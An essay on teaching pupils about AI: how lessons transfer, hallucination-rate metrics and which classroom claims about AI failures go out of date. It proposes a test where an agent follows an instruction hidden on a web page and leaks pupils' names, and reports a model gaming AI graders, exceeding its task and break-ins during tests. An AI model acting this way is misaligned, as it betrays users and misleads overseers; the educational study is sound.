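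Lateral reading has a good chance of transferring between websites because the steps are the same whatever the page is about. It should also work for many chatbot answers. With an agent, pupils would have to adapt it. Instead of leaving a page, they would ignore the agent's own report and check the sent-mail folder or the shop's list of orders. Pupils taught with websites may not think to do this, which is the same difficulty the students with the medical puzzle had.

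Inoculation against misinformation shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques, with an explanation, so that they can resist the real thing later. In 2021, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues tested how long the effect lasts, using a game in which players learn the techniques by producing fake news. The effect lasted at least three months when the researchers retested players regularly, but without regular retesting it was no longer statistically significant after two months. The repeated tests probably worked as practice. The effect of LLMimic, the game about training a language model, could fade in a similar way, but its researchers tested players only minutes later, too soon to tell.

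Protection against persuasion can spread to a subject the lesson never mentioned. In a 2012 experiment by Kimberly Parker and colleagues, messages that prepared students for arguments against using condoms also made their attitudes to binge drinking more resistant to persuasion. Both subjects concern risky behaviour among young adults, so this is fairly near transfer. The students' attitudes also became firmer, which is different from getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

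Misinformation is only partly comparable to AI. Misinformation techniques, such as stirring up fear, are designed to work on people, who change slowly, but a new AI model may fail in ways no earlier model did.

### What people infer from one AI answer

Pupils will form expectations about a new system whether or not a lesson has prepared them, often from the first few answers they see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form these expectations. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

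For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how well it would answer the other. When people did change their estimates, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict fairly well. It predicted that people would change their minds in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. A correct answer to a simple question about colours did little to raise people's confidence in a model's chemistry, but a wrong one made them doubt it.

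It is sensible to judge what a person can do from how they handle other tasks, since someone who can't name colours probably can't do chemistry either. Language models combine strengths and weaknesses in less familiar ways. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, the model Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question.

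A more capable model can therefore leave its users with more wrong answers, even if it does at least as well as a weaker one on every question. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. Someone who realises the first model can only do arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers. Someone who sees the second handle advanced calculus may trust it with basic calculus too. If they ask about all three subjects equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

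The evidence that this happened with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models with people's predicted expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted those expectations best. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 fitted the expectations worst. But the scores then ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a far smaller model. They came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference may be noise.

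The more important reading of the same scores seems to be that people failed to foresee the errors of weak and strong models alike. Because the score puts so much weight on wrong answers, it almost entirely measures how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. The score was about 0.38 for all eight models, which means people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions. These models date from 2023, and newer ones would get many of the questions right, but people probably still generalise from one answer.

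This makes it risky for teachers to rely on a single striking demonstration. Because people seem to revise their expectations more after an error, a funny mistake on an easy task may lower pupils' trust in the model on largely unrelated tasks. A run of impressive answers can make them trust it too much. Pupils could instead practise generalising by looking at one answer, predicting whether the model will get a second question right, and then checking. After twenty rounds they would have some idea of how often their predictions are wrong, which might be more useful with the next model than a list of what this one can't do.

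### A test with an unfamiliar system

The OECD says that the AILit Framework's foundation will last as technologies change. To test claims like this, a trial would need to vary both how teachers describe AI and how they teach its failures, then assess pupils months later on a system they have never used.

Schools would randomly assign whole classes to one of six versions of a four-hour course. A third of the classes would learn to describe AI as a tool, a third as a pattern-matcher and a third as an agent. Within each third, half of the classes would study a series of failures one at a time and learn a remedy for each. The other half would study the same failures, use detailed questions to compare them, state a principle and practise deciding when it applies. Another group of classes would spend the four hours on something unrelated to AI.

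Such a trial has to be large because pupils in the same class resemble each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two framings, researchers would need about 250 pupils per framing if they could assign pupils individually. If they assign whole classes of 25, and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, they need 1 + (24 × 0.1) = 3.4 times as many. That is about 850 pupils, or 34 classes, per framing. All three framings would take 102 classes, and the comparison group another 34. The trial would be expensive but not unrealistic, since the Chinese trial of the tool framing planned for a similar number of pupils.

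Six months later, a different teacher would introduce an agent that plans a school trip with pretend money, in a lesson that nobody connects with the AI course. The agent proposes 20 actions, and pupils approve or stop each one. Ten are fine. The other ten include going over budget for a better hotel, following an instruction hidden on a web page, and sending pupils' names to a company that doesn't need them. None involves the kind of invented fact the course covered. Pupils can check the budget, the agent's instructions and a record of its actions at any time.

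For Ibrahim and colleagues, overreliance also includes handing a task to a system when one shouldn't. So pupils should start by listing what they want to know about the agent, as the students in the eagle study did, and deciding which parts of the planning to delegate.

Testing pupils only on an agent would favour the classes that had heard AI described as an agent, since they would already know words like "goal" and "permission". Pupils should therefore also judge a second unfamiliar system that should suit the pattern-matcher classes, such as a program that identifies plants from photographs and fails on species missing from its training data. If a framing helped with both systems, that would be much stronger evidence that it is generally useful. Asking pupils to judge a new chatbot's answers as well would measure near transfer.

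The main outcome would be d′, which measures how well pupils tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, regardless of how readily they approve outputs in general. A higher d′ among pupils who took the course than in the comparison group would count in favour of transfer. If those pupils approved less of everything but their d′ was no higher, that would count against transfer of judgement, even though they would approve fewer incorrect outputs.

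Adding a hint to the task would help to explain a disappointing result. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half of the pupils in each class would get a note suggesting that they think back to earlier lessons about technology. If the note helped pupils from the AI course but not the comparison group, the AI pupils had remembered what they learned but hadn't noticed that it applied, like the students who needed a hint about the general. They would then need more practice in recognising cases where it applies. If the note made no difference, they had probably forgotten the lesson, or it wasn't useful for this system.

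A second session a few days later would measure preparation for future learning. Everyone would read a short guide to the agent and judge 20 new actions. If pupils from the AI course started at the same level as the others but improved more after reading the guide, the course would have taught them something the first session did not detect.

Higher confidence, lower trust in AI generally, or better marks on a test of how chatbots work should not count as transfer unless pupils' decisions also improved. If pupils improved with the new chatbot but with neither unfamiliar system, that would be evidence of near transfer only. If pupils from the course did worse than the comparison group, for example because they were busy checking hotel facts while the agent gave away their classmates' names, the lesson would have carried over but made their decisions worse.

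## Which lessons about AI failures go out of date

A pupil who correctly remembers a lesson about AI's limits can still be wrong, because the AI may have changed since. Saßmannshausen and Wagener argue that AI improves too quickly for any fixed picture of its abilities to stay accurate. Their own paper, dated February 2026, is an example. To show that language models struggle with difficult mathematics, it cites 2024 models that solved fewer than 2% of the problems in the FrontierMath test. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude later in 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

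Other classroom claims have lasted better. The table sorts eight common ones.

| Classroom claim | When it was typical | Leading systems in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI garbles writing in pictures | Until about 2025 | Often correct, but some tools still fail | Ageing |
| AI draws hands with extra fingers | 2022 and 2023 | Uncommon | Out of date |
| AI gets simple sums wrong | Early chatbots | Can contribute to research mathematics | Mostly out of date |
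| AI invents facts and sources | Since the first chatbots | Less often, with big differences between models | Still true |
| AI output can be biased | Throughout | Still happens, in changing forms | Still true |
| AI flatters its users | Since at least 2023 | Still happens | Still true |
| AI cannot reason | Plausible until about 2024 | Solves unfamiliar puzzles and open problems | Out of date as worded |
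| AI has no goals | Chatbots that only produced text | Agents pursue tasks, sometimes in unwanted ways | Misleading for agents |

### Pictures, sums and puzzles

The advice to count fingers is probably the most out of date. It used to help pupils spot AI-generated pictures, but a pupil who still relies on it may take a normal hand as evidence that a fake photograph is real. The advice to look for misspelled words in pictures is less clearly out of date. The Charleston map was full of misspellings in summer 2026, although other tools could already label a map correctly.

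Saßmannshausen and Wagener's examples of early arithmetic failures include adding 5 and 26 and deciding whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They also mention counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", a failure whose cause is worth teaching. A model receives the word as a few tokens, not as ten letters, so it cannot directly access the spelling. Newer models can get round this by writing the word out letter by letter or running a short program. The explanation is still correct, even though the example no longer works reliably in class.

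The lesson that "AI cannot reason" went out of date especially fast. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles that Dangol and colleagues gave to children. When François Chollet and colleagues described it in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

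Much smaller systems improved too. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year in the annual ARC contest, where entries run on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using a freely available language model, running for twelve hours on four graphics processors.

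Scores also depend on the software around a model. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules and aim of a game by playing it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when the software carried the model's reasoning over from one move to the next, but 70.3% on the standard setup. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

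Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model looked like a genuine advance. He said the key question was how robust its abilities were, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Mowshowitz similarly found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. A teacher could replace "AI cannot reason" with "AI can solve some very hard problems and then fail at something that looks easier".

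Mowshowitz also says the model is good at producing output that an AI grader will score highly, whether or not it matches what the user intended, and that it tends to go beyond its task. Given this and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, "AI has no goals" is a poor guide to what an agent will do. These results have no bearing on the separate claim that "AI has no feelings."

### Invented sources, bias and flattery

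AI-invented citations still appear in court cases, three years after lawyers first made news by citing non-existent cases. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving such citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. More lawyers were using AI models, and more people were probably looking for invented citations, so the increase doesn't mean that the models got worse.

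Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Incidents involving overreliance grew in number as AI spread, and their share of all incidents stayed roughly steady over the decade. Accidents can therefore increase even as systems improve, if people use them much more.

Classroom demonstrations of bias can stop working because the bias has changed form. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had shown German soldiers of the Second World War as people of different races. Google had tried to make the pictures more diverse and overcorrected. A teacher who asks for pictures of doctors to show that they are all white men may now get something else, and pupils could wrongly conclude that developers have solved the problem. Asking pupils to look for patterns across many outputs, as the Stanford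 CRAFT lesson does, works whichever way the bias runs.

More accurate models won't necessarily flatter less, because a model can flatter users without saying anything false. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that agreeable answers can reinforce users' existing beliefs and discourage users from examining them. A single score can't easily summarize either bias or flattery, so it is hard to say how much either has declined.

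### What a hallucination rate measures

Factual recall does have a score, but people often misread it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not what share of all its answers are wrong.

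In autumn 2026 the leading models' rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next table shows what such rates mean for all the questions in the test. Missing figures, marked "about", are calculated from the net score Artificial Analysis publishes, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

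| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly answered or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher rate than Gemini 4 Argon but also answers far more questions correctly. Which model is better for a pupil depends on whether the pupil can check the answers. A pupil who looks everything up may prefer the model that gets more right, while one who looks nothing up is safer with a model that often declines to answer.

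Even journalists who cover AI confuse these numbers. According to a summary in Voss's article, Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", a figure that seems to come from a run at a lower effort setting than the one in the table. In that run, the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it can have answered no more than about 2.3% of all the questions incorrectly.

These percentages also don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong about a pupil's homework, because Artificial Analysis picks hard questions and has removed those that too many models could answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 51%. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for the model and changed it to 2% the same day. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis used different tests, so a classroom poster that gave any of these figures as "how often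 AI is wrong" would mislead pupils.

Models have improved on this test overall. In November 2025, even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 gave more than six right answers for each wrong one, on a revised set of questions. But newer models don't always guess less. The hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11% between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had the highest accuracy of any model at its release and a hallucination rate of 86%, The Decoder reported.

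### When errors become rare

Lessons can also age because errors of the same kind become less frequent. In the Estonian trial, half of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong. Suppose that the AI were wrong only 2% of the time and pupils accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The share of correct decisions would be:

(1 − e) × R + e × (1 − W)

Here e is the share of AI answers that are wrong, R is the share of right answers pupils accept, and W is the share of wrong answers they accept.

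- Control group: 0.98 × 0.809 + 0.02 × (1 − 0.559) = 0.802, or about 80%
- Taught group: 0.98 × 0.632 + 0.02 × (1 − 0.487) = 0.630, or about 63%

The gap between the groups grows from about 5 percentage points in the trial to 17. Out of 1,000 answers, the taught pupils would reject about 174 more right ones than the control group and accept one or two fewer wrong ones. For the lesson to do more good than harm, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 120 times as damaging as rejecting a right one. With half of the answers wrong, two and a half times as damaging would have been enough.

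The calculation shows what happens to pupils who learn a fixed level of suspicion and keep it while the AI improves. It is not a forecast, because most people, including the taught pupils, would probably accept more answers after a run of good ones.

Adapting to a more reliable AI has its own danger, because a pupil who accepted every answer from an AI that is right 98% of the time would make 98% correct decisions even if they couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less as it proves more reliable, is partly a sensible response to the time it takes to find errors. If each check takes a minute and always catches an error, a pupil spends an average of two minutes per error found when half of the answers are wrong, but 50 minutes when 2% are.

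Saßmannshausen and Wagener describe research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI missed excellent applicants and made worse decisions than recruiters with a weaker AI or none. The recruiters with the better AI seem to have become careless and left the judgement to it. This is one experiment on hiring, and the result may not hold for other tasks.

Most people reasonably trust a calculator without checking its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters less because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models do many kinds of work, some more reliably than others. A pupil who stops checking a chatbot's algebra because it is always right may also stop checking its answers to history questions.

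Developers can most easily train away the failures that people or automatic tests detect, so the errors that remain are more likely to look correct. These errors may also do more harm, because people give bigger tasks to systems they have come to rely on.

Complacent users of a better AI could still suffer less harm overall. Suppose that pupils using the improved AI accept 95% of its wrong answers. They would accept 19 errors in every 1,000 answers, whereas the Estonian control group, at its actual rates, would accept about 280. The 19 errors would have to be about 15 times as damaging on average to do the same total harm. That seems unlikely for homework answers but is quite possible if the AI is spending money or sending out private information instead of answering questions.

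### Can teachers just update the examples?

Teachers have good reasons to keep using visible AI failures as examples. A six-fingered hand or a garbled map quickly gets a class's attention and can start a conversation about how AI works. Teachers can also replace old examples every year, as geography teachers do with population figures.

Publishers can feasibly update an online lesson every year, but that may not be often enough. In the eighteen months after May 2025, leading models went from failing ARC-AGI-2 to nearly mastering it, so an example chosen at the start of a school year could be out of date by the end. Some lessons also go longer than a year without an update. Common Sense Education's introductory lesson was still in its collection two years after its last one. Testing the examples beforehand, as Sivenas did, is a good precaution but takes time that many teachers don't have.

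Even updated examples can mislead pupils when errors are rare. If a teacher has to search harder each year for a mistake to show, pupils get an increasingly exaggerated idea of how often mistakes occur. The teacher could correct this by telling the class how many prompts it took to find one.

Old failures can stay useful if the lesson gives their dates. A class could compare an AI-generated picture of a six-fingered hand from 2023 with a current picture of a hand, or put an old arithmetic question to a new chatbot, and then discuss which of today's failures might disappear next and why. Pupils would learn that a statement about what AI can't do needs a date.

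### Habits that may last longer

Some lessons depend much less on what current models can do. Even if an AI made very few mistakes, it would still make sense for pupils to check important claims against an independent source, ask who is responsible for the system and limit what it is allowed to do. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, since nobody appears to have followed pupils from one generation of AI to the next to see which lessons lasted. Research on transfer also gives reason to doubt that pupils will apply even a good habit without practice.

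Clerc and colleagues make a modest version of this argument for their French workshop. They don't expect two hours of teaching to produce stable expertise, but they think it can introduce habits that pupils begin to apply when they use a chatbot. They also suggest that pupils may already know how to question an explanation but fail to do so when the text is fluent and confident.

Pupils will need to change how they check AI answers as errors become rarer. They can't look up everything, and fewer of the remaining errors will look odd to them. They could decide what to check by how much harm a mistake could do and whether they could undo it. Checking a date in a practice quiz can wait, but a medicine dose needs checking even if the chatbot has been right a hundred times.

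The lesson about responsibility depends least on how capable AI is. Voss reports that a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted fifteen non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A more accurate model would have made the mistake less likely, but the lawyers would still have been responsible for what they filed.

Limits on permissions may matter more as AI improves, because people will want to let it do more. Mowshowitz quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx test, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. This is progress, but the score is still low enough that there is good reason to have a person approve an agent's important actions. The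 right limits will change as scores like this rise, so pupils need to learn how to decide what an agent may do, not just memorise what is safe in 2026.
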